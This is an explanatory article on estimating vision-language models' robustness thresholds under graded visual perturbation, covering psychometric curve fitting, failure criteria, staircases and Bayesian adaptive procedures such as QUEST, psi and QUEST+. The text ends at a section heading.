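# Measuring Robustness Thresholds of Vision-Language Models under Graded Visual Perturbation

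## What a robustness threshold is

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. For example, a user can show it a photograph and ask how many people are in it. With enough noise, blur or covering added to the images, a model that answered most questions correctly will get most of them wrong. A model's robustness threshold is the amount of degradation at which its accuracy falls to a stated level.

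A robustness threshold applies only to one model, one kind of degradation and one set of questions. The idea comes from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how perception changes with the physical strength of a stimulus. For example, the faintest tone a listener can hear is a threshold. Anyone who reports a threshold has to choose a scale for the degradation and a level of accuracy that counts as failure, and the choice of accuracy level can reverse the ranking of two models.

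### Perturbations and their scales

A graded perturbation is a change to an image whose strength depends on a number that the experimenter sets. Five kinds are common. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to every pixel, and the number is the standard deviation of those amounts. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and the number is the width of the weighting kernel in pixels. Occlusion covers part of the image, and the number is the share covered. JPEG compression discards fine detail to make the file smaller, and the number is the quality setting. Contrast reduction moves every pixel towards a uniform grey, and the number is a factor between 1, which leaves the image unchanged, and 0, which makes it entirely grey.

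Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, applied 42 graded perturbations to the images shown to eleven open-weight VLMs, each at three strengths. Their settings for the five kinds give a sense of the usual range:

| Perturbation | What the number measures | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation, with brightness running from 0 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
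| Gaussian blur | kernel radius in pixels | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Random occlusion | share of the image covered | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| JPEG compression | quality setting | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Contrast reduction | contrast factor | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Studies use "low" and "high" for different amounts of perturbation. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) includes noise with a standard deviation of 25 in its mildest level. That is about 0.10 of the usual 0 to 255 pixel range, which is the harshest noise in the table. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) uses JPEG quality 30 as its mildest setting, well below the table's middle value. A threshold of "level 2" therefore means little without the physical value, such as the noise standard deviation or JPEG quality.

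Even the same physical setting can do unequal damage to different images. A blur of 2.5 pixels can wipe out small print in a thumbnail and barely affect a large photograph, and a model that shrinks large images before processing them will shrink the blur as well. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026), a study of medical VLMs, applies blur at each image's native resolution, before the model resizes it, so the same blur width can affect images of different sizes unequally. It puts noise and blur on a shared index from 0, a clean image, to 14, an all-black one. The index only ranks severity, so step 7 of noise and step 7 of blur need not do equal damage. A model with a noise threshold at step 6 and a blur threshold at step 9 is therefore not necessarily better at handling blur than noise, but two models' noise thresholds can be compared with each other.

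For JPEG quality and contrast, smaller numbers mean more damage. Below, x stands for any perturbation scale, reversed where necessary so that a larger x means a worse image.

### The psychometric function

The psychometric function is the curve that gives the probability of a correct answer at each strength. Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, set out the form that much of vision science uses. They wrote it for stimuli that become easier as x grows. For damage, the curve has to fall instead:

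P(correct) = g + (1 − g − l) F(x), with F(x) = 1 / (1 + e^((x − a)/s))

F is a logistic curve that falls from 1 to 0. Other S-shaped curves, such as the Weibull or the cumulative Gaussian, would also work. The rest of the formula rescales F to lie between a floor and a ceiling.

The floor, g, is the guess rate, which is the proportion of correct answers when the image carries no usable evidence. Blind guessing among four options gives g = 0.25, and in forced-choice experiments Wichmann and Hill fix g at one divided by the number of options. This is risky with VLMs because they can often infer the answer from the wording of the question, so it is better to measure g by withholding the image.

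The ceiling is 1 − l, where l is the lapse rate, the error rate on clean images. Leaving l out can distort the fit. Wichmann and Hill describe an observer who completes six blocks of about 50 trials and makes no errors in the easiest block until the last trial, when a blink leads to a wrong guess. If the analyst fixes l at zero, that single error cuts the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560, because the curve can fit a mistake on an easy stimulus only by becoming shallower everywhere. If l is free to vary, its estimate is 0.014 and the slope hardly changes.

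Wichmann and Hill capped l at 0.06 because they held that a human observer who lapses more often needs to be encouraged or replaced. This limit is too low for VLMs. In the main comparison by Saxena and colleagues, the nine models got between 9% and 15% of clean questions wrong on MMBench, a general test of visual understanding, and between 58% and 69% wrong on MMMU-Pro, a set of professional-level problems. Most of these errors are on questions that the model cannot answer however sharp the picture is, rather than lapses of attention, and l has to be large enough to account for them.

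The midpoint a is the perturbation strength at which F = 0.5, meaning the model has lost half of the accuracy it gained from the image. The scale s sets how gradual the loss is. Most of the fall, from F = 0.88 to F = 0.12, happens between a − 2s and a + 2s. The smaller s is, the more abruptly accuracy falls, so two models with the same midpoint can differ a good deal in how early their accuracy starts to fall noticeably.

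For a person, P(correct) describes how often a single observer gets a faint stimulus right. Many VLM experiments switch off random sampling, so the model gives the same answer every time it sees the same image and question. Such a model is either right or wrong on any one image, and the smooth curve shows the share of images in a collection that it still answers correctly at each perturbation strength. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* finds a breaking point for each image by degrading it step by step and keeping the first version that the model no longer recognises. If those breaking points are widely scattered, the curve for the whole collection will be shallow even though the model fails abruptly on each image.

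### Three criteria for failure

A curve's threshold depends on which accuracy level counts as failure. The simplest rule fixes that level at, say, 60%, and the threshold is the perturbation strength at which the curve crosses it. *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* defines thresholds this way, by a target proportion correct. Another rule uses the point halfway between the curve's floor and ceiling, as *Spectral-temporal processing of naturalistic sounds in monkeys and humans* does for listeners. Robustness benchmarks tend to use a fixed drop from clean accuracy.

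An invented example shows how far apart the three can come. Models A and B answer four-option questions, so g = 0.25 for both. Both have a = 40 and s = 8. They differ only in clean accuracy, which is 95% for A and 70% for B, so that l is 0.05 and 0.30. To find a threshold, one works out the value of F that the criterion requires and then solves for x:

x = a + s ln((1 − F)/F)

Under the midpoint rule, F is 0.5 by definition, so the logarithm is zero and both thresholds are 40. At that point, accuracy is 60% for A and 47.5% for B, but each model has lost half of the accuracy it gained from the picture.

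Under a fixed 60% rule, A reaches 60% accuracy when F = (0.60 − 0.25)/0.70 = 0.5, so its threshold is again 40. B reaches it when F = (0.60 − 0.25)/0.45 = 0.78, so its threshold is 40 − 10 = 30. B's response to damage has not changed, but its threshold is lower than A's because its accuracy on undamaged images is closer to 60%.

If failure is defined as a drop of ten points from clean accuracy, A fails at 85%, at a perturbation strength of about 26. B fails at 60%, at a strength of about 30, so it now looks more robust. B's accuracy can fall only 45 points before it reaches its floor, against 70 for A, so a ten-point drop is a larger share of B's range and takes a stronger perturbation to produce.

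| Criterion | Threshold of A | Threshold of B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed accuracy of 60% | 40 | 30 |
| Midpoint between clean accuracy and guess rate | 40 | 40 |
| Ten points below clean accuracy | 26 | 30 |

A drop can also be relative. *BRUCE* (2026), a benchmark for scientific images, computes the loss as one minus the ratio of perturbed to clean accuracy. Saxena and colleagues count a failure as severe when a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. By that rule, A and B fail at nearly the same point, about 25 and 26 respectively.

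A model that leads in clean conditions can fall behind under perturbation. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested robot-control models that work from camera images and instructions. In clean conditions, AVA-VLA succeeded at 95% of tasks and CogACT at 94%, but under perturbation AVA-VLA fell to about 50% and CogACT to 58%.

The right rule depends on the question. A fixed accuracy threshold suits a company that needs 90% of its invoices read correctly, because the reason a model falls short doesn't matter to it. For comparing how well two models' vision withstands damage, the midpoint is the fairest of the three, because it removes differences in clean accuracy and guessing. Saxena and colleagues use an equivalent measure, which divides the drop in accuracy by the "visual gain", meaning clean accuracy minus accuracy with no image. A model is at its midpoint when that ratio reaches 50%, provided that the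 no-image accuracy is a good estimate of g.

The midpoint is unreliable when the ceiling and floor are close together. On MMMU-Pro, removing the image lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's score by only 7.1 points, so its midpoint is about 3.5 points below its clean score of 31.5%. The standard error of a score on the 532 questions used is about 2 points, so a threshold measured there would mostly reflect chance. A fixed 60% rule would not work on that test either, because the best clean score among the nine models was 42% and all of them would have failed before any image was damaged.

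The formula also assumes that accuracy never drops below g, but VLMs can break this assumption by not answering. In *Losing the Plot* (2025), a study of degraded charts, models given a blurred chart often responded with a request for a clean one. If a scorer marks these responses wrong, measured accuracy will fall below the rate of blind guessing, even though requesting a clean chart may well have been sensible.

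### Thresholds and averages

Thresholds for artificial vision are older than VLMs. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues had people and three image-recognition networks sort the same kinds of degraded picture into 16 categories. The people saw each image for 200 milliseconds. Moderate noise lowered VGG-16's accuracy from 90% to 44%, but average human accuracy only from 81% to 75%. The researchers then estimated the noise or other degradation strength at which each observer scored 50%, by drawing a straight line between the two nearest measurements. This fixed-accuracy threshold has the bias that models A and B illustrate, but the gap between people and networks was too wide for the choice of rule to matter much.

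*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) extended the comparison to twelve degradations and 82,880 human trials. People were again more robust than the networks to nearly all of the degradations. The networks also failed differently from people. Under strong noise, for example, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" for almost every image.

The other line of work summarised robustness with an average. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions at five severities to a standard set of photographs. For each corruption, they added up a network's errors over the five severities and divided by the total for AlexNet, an early network they used as the baseline. The mean of the 15 ratios is the mean corruption error. ResNet-50 scored 76.7,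 better than AlexNet's 100, but it also made far fewer errors on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%). After subtracting the clean errors, Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no improvement in robustness from AlexNet to the ResNets.

That subtraction solves part of the problem, but an average over severities still mixes the height of the curve with its position. A threshold separates them. Suppose a benchmark tests at strengths 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Model A from the example above averages 73%, and so does a third model, C, which has the same guess rate and scale but a clean accuracy of 80% and a midpoint of 52.5. Yet A leads by 93% to 80% at strength 10 and trails by 41% to 57% at strength 50. The average doesn't show this difference, which would matter to someone choosing a model for a dim warehouse. The average also depends on which severities the benchmark includes. Without the two harshest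 levels, A averages 87% and C 79%. The midpoints stay at 40 and 52.5 whichever strengths the test includes, as long as it covers enough of the curve to fit them.

A threshold leaves out the slope of the accuracy curve and the clean accuracy, so any report should include both alongside it. It also assumes monotonicity, meaning that stronger perturbation never makes a correct answer more likely. If accuracy falls below the criterion and then rises above it again, there is no single threshold. Adaptive procedures, which choose each new perturbation strength based on the answers so far, rely on the same assumption.

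The early human comparisons do not describe current models. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 models against 90 people, and the best models beat the people on most of the 17 datasets. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found ImageNet-C close to saturation and argued that it no longer tests anything unfamiliar, since the web images used to train newer models already include plenty of blur, noise and compression. They built six stranger distortions and set the strengths so that accuracy would run from near-perfect to chance, which is also the range a psychometric fit needs. The best models matched or beat the best human observers on these distortions.

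### Failing and noticing

A model's failure threshold, the perturbation strength at which it starts to give wrong answers, is different from its just noticeable difference (JND), the smallest change an observer can reliably report. People usually notice a change before it causes errors. For example, a reader sees that a page is blurred long before the words become illegible. A VLM's JND need not lie below its failure threshold. If a model starts to fail at blur strength 40 but can report blur only from strength 60, then between those strengths it gives wrong answers and cannot reliably report the blur.

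Some models respond to damage far too weak to cause errors. In one test from *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), models had to pick at random among four roses that were identical except for a 1% blur on the edge of one, which people do not casually notice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the blurred rose in 44 of 50 trials in English and in all 50 in Chinese. The blurred rose was in the third position, so a habit of picking that position would produce the same counts. To tell whether the model responded to the blur, we need to know how it chooses when none of the four roses is blurred. Even if the blur did change the model's choice, that is weaker evidence than a report that it sees blur.

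*DistortBench* (2026) tests whether VLMs can identify the type of distortion in an image. One version of Qwen3.5 27B was right 65% of the time at the mildest level, 54% at the third and 73% at the fifth, which is the harshest. Human annotators also did best at the fifth level. Accuracy on ordinary visual questions generally falls as distortion increases, so one ability can improve while the other declines, and a score on one doesn't reliably indicate the other.

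Whether a model detects damage to an image also depends on the type of damage. In *Losing the Plot*, the models that requested a clean chart when given a blurred one seldom mentioned noise, compression or altered colours, and often answered even when people could no longer tell the charts apart.

A model's forecast of its own accuracy is different from its robustness threshold. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) gave models three example questions at one level of degradation and asked them to predict how many of 100 such questions they would get right. Of 25 models, 24 predicted lower accuracy under blur and 23 under occlusion. Most predicted too large a drop, often to zero. They did not account for the guessing rate g, and their accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell only to that level.

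## How adaptive procedures find a threshold in few trials

A trial is one question about one image at one perturbation strength. The threshold is unknown before testing, so the hard part of measuring it is choosing which strengths to test. Adaptive procedures use the answers so far to place most trials near the threshold, where they are most useful.

### Fixed strengths

The oldest approach is the method of constant stimuli. It is still the most common, according to *A Faster, More Reliable Way to Measure Visual Perception*, a news page from Smith-Kettlewell, an eye research institute. The experimenter picks several stimulus strengths in advance, runs the same number of trials at each in random order, and fits a psychometric function to the results. *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics* (Levitt, 1971) credits the method with covering a wide range, which lets the experimenter check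 whether the curve has the assumed shape. But it is inefficient for estimating a single point on the curve, because most trials fall some distance from that point.

Fisher information, a measure of how much one observation reveals about an unknown quantity, shows how large the waste is. For the midpoint a of the psychometric function, a trial at strength x contributes

I(x) = (dP/da)² / (P(1 − P))

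where P is the probability of a correct answer at x. The numerator is large where the curve is steep, because a small shift in the midpoint then changes P a good deal. The denominator is the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer. If the experimenter already knows g, l and s, the standard error of the estimated midpoint is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information.

Take model A from the earlier example, with g = 0.25, l = 0.05, a = 40 and s = 8. A trial at strength 40 contributes 0.0020. The table compares trials at other strengths with it:

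| Strength | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93% | 90% | 79% | 60% | 41% | 30% | 27% |
| Information, relative to a trial at 40 | 3% | 20% | 70% | 100% | 48% | 9% | 1% |

Seven trials, one at each strength, give about as much information about the threshold as two and a half trials at 40. Thirty trials at 40 would give a standard error of about 4, and the seven-strength design would need about 84 trials to match that. Placing all thirty trials at 40 would require already knowing the threshold, but adaptive procedures come close to the same precision by using earlier responses to choose later strengths.

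### Bisection

The fastest search works when the model always gives the same answer to the same image. Suppose an experimenter has 64 versions of one image, numbered from least to most perturbed, and the model's answer changes exactly once, from right to wrong. If the model is certain to fail on version 64, the first wrong answer could come at any of the 64 versions. Testing the middle of the remaining range rules out half of them each time, so six tests are enough, because 2⁶ = 64.

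For example, suppose the first wrong answer comes at version 23. The model fails at 32, so the first wrong answer is at 32 or earlier. It then succeeds at 16, fails at 24, succeeds at 20 and 22, and fails at 23, which shows that 23 is the first version it gets wrong.

A single lucky guess makes this search put the flip in the wrong place. If the model guesses right at version 32, the experimenter discards versions 1 to 32. The model then fails at 48, 40, 36, 34 and 33, so the search puts the flip at 33, which is ten versions too high, and nothing in the record shows the error. On a four-option question, the search finds the correct flip only if the model's blind guesses miss at 32, 24 and 23, which has a probability of 0.75³, or 42%.

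Bisection also finds the breaking point of only one image. To estimate the curve for a whole collection, the experimenter draws a new image at random for each trial, so even a model with random sampling switched off answers correctly with probability P at each strength. The procedures below are designed for such probabilistic answers.

### Staircases

A staircase moves the strength up or down by a simple rule. In its plainest form, the experimenter makes the perturbation one step stronger after a correct answer and one step weaker after an error. If p is the probability of a correct answer at the current strength and d is the size of the step, the average move is

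p × d − (1 − p) × d

The expected change in perturbation strength after each trial is zero when p, the probability of a correct answer, is 0.5. The staircase climbs at milder strengths, where correct answers outnumber errors, and falls at harsher ones. It therefore hovers around the strength at which the model gets half the questions right.

Half right is a poor target for two-option questions because guessing alone gets half of them right, so the staircase has no threshold to settle at. *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator* (Lilljebjörn, Kharrazi and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to an earlier study that used the plain rule to measure how well people in a car feel differences in acceleration. The earlier study's estimates may lie below any difference that people can reliably detect.

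To aim at a higher accuracy, the experimenter can wait for two correct answers in a row before making the task harder, while still making it easier after any error. From a given strength, the staircase moves to a harsher one with probability p². It moves to a milder one if the model gets the first question wrong, with probability 1 − p, or gets the first right and the second wrong, with probability p(1 − p). Those add up to 1 − p². The two moves balance when p² = 0.5, which gives p = 0.707. Longer runs of correct answers work the same way:

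| Correct answers in a row before a harder step | Condition for balance | Accuracy where it settles | Strength for model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p = 0.5 | 50% | 44.7 |
| 2 | p² = 0.5 | 70.7% | 34.9 |
| 3 | p³ = 0.5 | 79.4% | 30.0 |
| 4 | p⁴ = 0.5 | 84.1% | 26.5 |

Papers on hearing and vision call the two-answer rule "one up, two down", because in those experiments a lower level makes the stimulus harder to detect. The directions reverse for a perturbation.

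Each of these rules targets a fixed accuracy, so they share the drawback of the fixed criterion in the previous section. Model B has a clean accuracy of 70%, so it does not reach 70.7% at any strength. A two-answer staircase would lower the perturbation strength until it reached the undamaged image, then stay there. An experimenter who wants the midpoint needs a different target for each model (60% for A and 47.5% for B), and none of the rules in the table targets either value.

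Unequal steps solve this. Kaernbach (1991), in *Simple adaptive testing with the weighted up-down method*, proposed moving after every answer but by different amounts. Let h be the step towards harder images after a correct answer and e the step towards easier ones after an error. The moves balance when p × h = (1 − p) × e, so

e / h = p / (1 − p)

To target 75% correct, the easier step must be three times the harder one. For model A's midpoint of 60%, the ratio is 1.5, for example 3 units easier and 2 units harder. Kaernbach's printed equation swaps the two step sizes, although the text gives the correct rule for 75%. Lilljebjörn and colleagues give the equation correctly. They used a ratio of 2, which targets 67%, and ran 20 trials per condition.

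In an invented run with model A, the target is the perturbation strength at which the model answers 75% of trials correctly. The strength starts at 20, rises by 4 after each correct answer and falls by 12 after each error.

| Trials | Strengths | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 20, 24, 28, 32, 36 | four right, then one wrong |
| 6–8 | 24, 28, 32 | two right, then one wrong |
| 9–14 | 20, 24, 28, 32, 36, 40 | five right, then one wrong |
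| 15 | 28 | right |

A reversal is a trial at which the staircase changes direction. This run has six, with peaks at 36, 32 and 40 and valleys at 24, 20 and 28. Their average gives a threshold estimate of 30, and the true 75% point is 32.7. Levitt recommended continuing for at least six or eight reversals and averaging an even number of them, so that the average includes as many peaks as valleys. The experimenter can instead fit a psychometric function to all fifteen answers, as Lilljebjörn and colleagues did with their own data.

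A staircase with larger steps reaches the region of the threshold sooner but swings more widely around it. In Kaernbach's simulations of a two-option task, the best average step was about a sixth of the distance over which F goes from 0.2 to 0.8. With s = 8 that distance is 22 units, so the steps for a 75% target would be about 2 and 6. The run above used steps nearly twice as large. When the slope is unknown, it is safer to start with steps that are too large, because a staircase with very small steps can use up its trials before it gets near the threshold. Levitt advised starting with a large step and halving it at intervals.

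### Bayesian procedures

In a staircase, the next perturbation strength depends only on the current strength and the last answer or two. A Bayesian procedure instead keeps a probability for every candidate threshold and updates all of them after each answer.

Andrew Watson and Denis Pelli published the best-known early version, QUEST, in 1983. King-Smith, Grigsby and colleagues explain its steps in *Efficient and Unbiased Modifications of the QUEST Threshold Method* (1994). Before any testing, the experimenter assigns a probability to each candidate threshold. These probabilities are called the prior. Watson and Pelli used a bell curve based on experience. King-Smith and colleagues used a curve with a longer tail towards high thresholds, which they fitted to 18,944 thresholds from their own laboratory. The experimenter runs each trial at the most probable candidate, then multiplies each candidate's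 probability by the chance of the observed answer if that candidate were the true threshold. The revised probabilities, called the posterior, serve as the prior for the next trial.

QUEST estimates only the threshold, so the experimenter has to set the curve's other parameters. *Estimation of Olfactory Sensitivity Using a Bayesian Adaptive Method*, for instance, used QUEST to test people's sense of smell. The test assumed a guess rate of one third, a lapse rate of 0.01 and a fixed slope, and updated only the threshold estimate as the answers came in.

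To work through one update by hand, suppose g = 0.25, l = 0.05 and s = 8, and the midpoint is equally likely to be 20, 40 or 60. The model gives a wrong answer for an image at strength 40.

| Candidate midpoint | Probability before | Chance of an error at 40 | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.333 | 0.697 | 0.232 | 0.58 |
| 40 | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.133 | 0.33 |
| 60 | 0.333 | 0.103 | 0.034 | 0.09 |

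The psychometric function gives the chances of an error. If the midpoint were 20, an image at strength 40 would be well past it, so F would be 0.076, accuracy would be 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.076 = 0.303, and the chance of an error would be 0.697. The products add up to 0.4, so dividing each by 0.4 makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

A correct answer would have moved the probabilities less, to 0.17, 0.33 and 0.50, because a quarter of blind guesses are correct.

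After the wrong answer, QUEST would next test at 20, now the most probable midpoint. King-Smith and colleagues preferred to test at the average of the posterior, which is 30 here, and called their version ZEST. In their simulations, testing at the average gave more precise thresholds than testing at the most probable value. If the model gets an image at strength 30 right, 40 becomes the most probable candidate, with a probability of 0.46, and the average rises to about 35.

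The original QUEST makes its final estimate by dividing the prior out of the posterior and taking the peak of what remains, according to the documentation of Psychtoolbox, a collection of programs for vision experiments. The prior therefore helps to choose which strengths to test but does not bias the reported threshold towards what the experimenter expected.

#### Psi and expected entropy

Leonid Kontsevich and Christopher Tyler's psi method (1999) estimates the slope as well as the threshold, so its posterior covers a grid of threshold and slope pairs, each defining a candidate curve. The simulations in *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* used 79 thresholds and 12 slopes, or 948 candidate curves, with the guess rate fixed at 0.5 and the lapse rate at zero. The estimate is the mean of the posterior.

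Psi also chooses the next strength differently, using entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over the candidates. Entropy is zero when one candidate is certain. For each possible next strength, the program calculates the posterior that would follow a correct answer and the one that would follow an error. It then averages the entropies of the two posteriors, weighted by how likely each answer is, and picks the strength with the lowest average.

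In the three-candidate example, with the slope held fixed for simplicity, the posterior has an entropy of 1.29 bits after the wrong answer at 40. A trial at 20 would reduce it to 1.19 bits on average, a trial at 30 to 1.15 and a trial at 40 to 1.17. Of these three strengths, the entropy rule picks 30. A trial at 20 is less useful because the model will probably get it right whichever candidate is true.

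Estimating the slope takes far more trials than estimating the threshold. *Efficient Adaptive Sampling of the Psychometric Function by Maximizing Information Gain*, which describes a faster relative of psi, reports comparable accuracy after about 30 trials for the threshold and 500 for the slope. This is partly because, as Levitt showed, trials at the curve's midpoint are best for locating it but give no information about the slope, which requires trials on either side. A procedure that estimates both has to divide its trials between the midpoint and the levels around it.

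#### Psi-marginal and QUEST+

The guess and lapse rates are harder to deal with. Adaptive trials cluster around the threshold, so they reveal little about the top of the curve, as *Psychophysical measurements in children* points out. An experimenter who assumes the wrong lapse rate may get a biased threshold and slope. Prins, who proposed psi-marginal in 2013, explains that estimating the lapse rate afterwards doesn't remove the bias and can make it worse. Making the procedure estimate the lapse rate as a goal in itself uses many trials on a parameter that isn't of interest.

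Psi-marginal keeps a posterior over the threshold, slope and lapse rate (and the guess rate, if that is also unknown). Before calculating the entropy, it sums the probabilities over all values of the lapse rate (and guess rate, if included), so that only uncertainty about the threshold and slope counts. It tests an easy image when uncertainty about the lapse rate mainly limits the threshold estimate, and otherwise stays near the threshold.

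QUEST+ (Watson, 2017) extends the entropy rule to any number of stimulus dimensions, curve parameters and possible responses. An experimenter could vary blur and noise together, or record "declined to answer" separately from "wrong", which would suit VLMs that respond by requesting a clearer chart. QUEST+ picks the stimulus expected to leave the lowest entropy over all the parameters, including any guess or lapse rates the experimenter leaves free, whereas the original QUEST tests at the most probable threshold. *Empirical validation of QUEST+ in PSE and JND estimations* found fewer than ten published studies with results from the method, even though free code was available in several versions.

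The simplest stopping rule for QUEST, psi, psi-marginal and QUEST+ is a fixed number of trials. Each method also keeps a posterior, so the experimenter can instead stop once the posterior is narrow enough. For QUEST, that means a small enough interval or variance for the threshold. For the other three, it can mean an entropy below a set limit. The posterior depends on the assumed curve, so if that curve is wrong, the posterior can narrow around the wrong threshold and end the test early.

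### Choice rules learned in advance

Psi chooses each perturbation strength based only on how much the next trial is expected to reveal. A strength that is slightly less informative now might make later trials more informative, but working through every possible sequence of answers takes too much computation. Recent methods do most of this computation beforehand by training a neural network on simulated observers.

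Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ALINE*, trained a network that takes the trials so far and returns both the next stimulus and an estimate of the parameters. In each training round, a simulator draws an observer with known parameters and the network tests it. The network receives a reward whenever a new answer raises the probability that its estimate assigns to the true values. Training adds up the rewards over the whole run, so the network can learn to choose trials that improve the estimate later. The user can also specify which parameters matter.

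Huang and colleagues compared ALINE with QUEST+ and psi-marginal on simulated observers. ALINE estimated the threshold and slope about as accurately as the two older methods. ALINE and psi-marginal estimated the guess and lapse rates much better than QUEST+, because QUEST+ used its trials on the threshold and slope, which are easier to estimate. ALINE concentrated on extreme stimuli, where an error is more likely to be a lapse and a success is more likely to be a guess. It was also ten times faster than the older methods. This speed matters little with a single noise scale, since a computer can evaluate psi's 948 curves almost instantly, but it should matter more when a test varies several things together.

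ALINE's main weakness is that its prior is built in during training, so changing the prior requires retraining. Its successor, IMBUE, introduced in *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), lets the user supply a prior or the trials of earlier observers when the test begins. This information could be misleading, so a filter compares each piece with the answers so far and drops any that do not fit.

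In a simulated yes-or-no task with 30 trials, IMBUE received data from five earlier observers. When those observers resembled the current one, IMBUE estimated threshold and slope more accurately than ALINE, QUEST+ and psi-marginal from the second trial onwards, though its advantage shrank towards the end. When they did not, it did about as well as the methods without outside data. The gain is therefore greatest in short tests, and the method might help someone who has already measured several similar models. However, Zhao and colleagues note that the filter, which checks the outside data against the current observer's answers, is least reliable in the first few trials, when there are few answers.

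### How fast a procedure can be

In *On the Optimality of Tracking Fisher Information in Adaptive Testing*, Kim, Ahn and Min (2025) proved a limit on how quickly any sensible procedure can find a threshold, and showed that a simple procedure reaches it. They write about a student's ability and the difficulty of exam questions, but the same mathematics applies to a threshold and the strength of a perturbation.

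After each answer, the procedure estimates the threshold as the value at which the expected number of correct answers so far equals the actual number. It then tests at the strength that would have the highest Fisher information if that estimate were correct. On a logistic curve without guesses or lapses, this is the strength with 50% accuracy. For model A it is about 38, where accuracy is 64%, because guessing makes stronger perturbations less informative.

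Let ε be the margin of error that the experimenter will accept and T the number of trials. For small margins, the chance that the estimate misses by more than ε shrinks roughly as

e^(−T × I × ε² / 2)

where I is the information from a trial at the best strength. No procedure whose errors eventually die out can make this chance shrink faster in the long run. The formula also shows what precision costs. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many trials. Reducing the permitted chance of a miss from 5% to 0.25% only doubles the number.

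The result is also relevant to staircases. In 1951 Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro proposed a search that moves by c(1 − p)/n after a correct answer on trial n and by −cp/n after an error, where p is now the target accuracy and c is a constant. With a target of 75%, the moves are in the ratio 1 to 3, as in Kaernbach's rule, but they shrink as the test goes on. Kim and colleagues show that, with the best choice of c, this search behaves almost identically to their own procedure in long tests. Given enough trials, a weighted staircase with shrinking steps is therefore close to optimal for finding a single threshold. The theorem does not establish which method is best after 30 trials, when the starting point and the prior still matter.

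### Four assumptions

Levitt listed four assumptions behind these methods. Each is used at a particular step in the mathematics, so some procedures depend on it more than others. The next section covers what happens when the assumptions don't hold.

Bisection needs monotonicity (more perturbation never helps) to discard half of the range after each answer. A staircase needs accuracy to be above the target at milder strengths and below it at harsher ones, so that it moves back towards the threshold. If accuracy falls below the target, recovers above it and falls again, the staircase can settle at either downward crossing, depending on where it starts. A Bayesian update counts an error as evidence for low thresholds only because F falls as the strength rises. Levitt considered monotonicity the only assumption that a staircase cannot do without.

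Stationarity means that the curve does not change during the test. A Bayesian procedure multiplies the probabilities of all the answers, using the same threshold in every term, so an answer from trial 1 counts as much as one from trial 100. If the threshold drifts, the posterior narrows around a value that the threshold may never have had. A staircase with constant steps can follow a slow drift, which Levitt considered one of its most useful features, but a staircase with shrinking steps loses this ability. For a VLM, the order of the images also matters. If the easy images come first, the curve will shift partway through the test even though the model has not changed.

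Independence means that an answer depends on the current stimulus and not on earlier trials. The Bayesian product multiplies the probabilities of separate answers, and the two-answer staircase squares p. Both steps are valid only if the answers are independent. If an experimenter shows the same degraded image twice to a model with random sampling switched off, the second answer always matches the first. The chance of two correct answers is then p rather than p², and the staircase settles at 50% instead of 70.7%. Drawing a new image for each trial avoids this.

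Levitt also suggested a way to check whether responses are independent. The experimenter runs two identical staircases together, taking the next trial from one after every correct answer and from the other after every error. If earlier answers don't affect later ones, the two staircases should agree to within sampling error. For one listener detecting a faint tone, the expected gap between them was about one decibel.

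The remaining assumption is that the curve has the right form, including its guess and lapse rates. A plain staircase doesn't use the curve to choose its steps. In a Bayesian update, every number in the column of error chances comes from the curve, so a wrong lapse rate affects each step. Consider an error at strength 10, a mild perturbation, with midpoints of 20, 40 and 60 equally likely and g and s as before. If the experimenter assumes a lapse rate of 0.01, a common setting for people, the probability that the midpoint is 20 rises from 0.33 to 0.82. With a lapse rate of 0.30, which is right for model B, it rises only to 0.40, because a model that fails 30% of clean questions will often fail a mildly damaged one too. *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds* warns that a wrong fixed slope can also bias the threshold.

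An experimenter who does not trust any particular formula can let the curve take any smooth shape. Wu, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed Likelihood Variational Gaussian Processes*, did this to find which camera offsets in a virtual-reality headset people detect less than 75% of the time. They still included known facts, such as that accuracy must be 50% when there is no offset. In simulations, constraining the curve directly with such facts made the search more accurate than adding made-up trials to represent them. For a VLM, the equivalent facts would be its accuracy on clean images and its accuracy with the image withheld, both of which an experimenter can measure before the search.

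## Tests of the procedures on simulated and human observers

A researcher testing a person or a VLM does not know the true threshold, so cannot check an estimate against it. In a simulation, a program generates answers from a curve with known parameters, a procedure estimates the threshold from those answers, and the researcher compares the estimate with the true value. The researcher can also build a fault into the simulated observer, such as drift or a curve that changes direction, to see how much it worsens the estimates.

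### Curves that change direction

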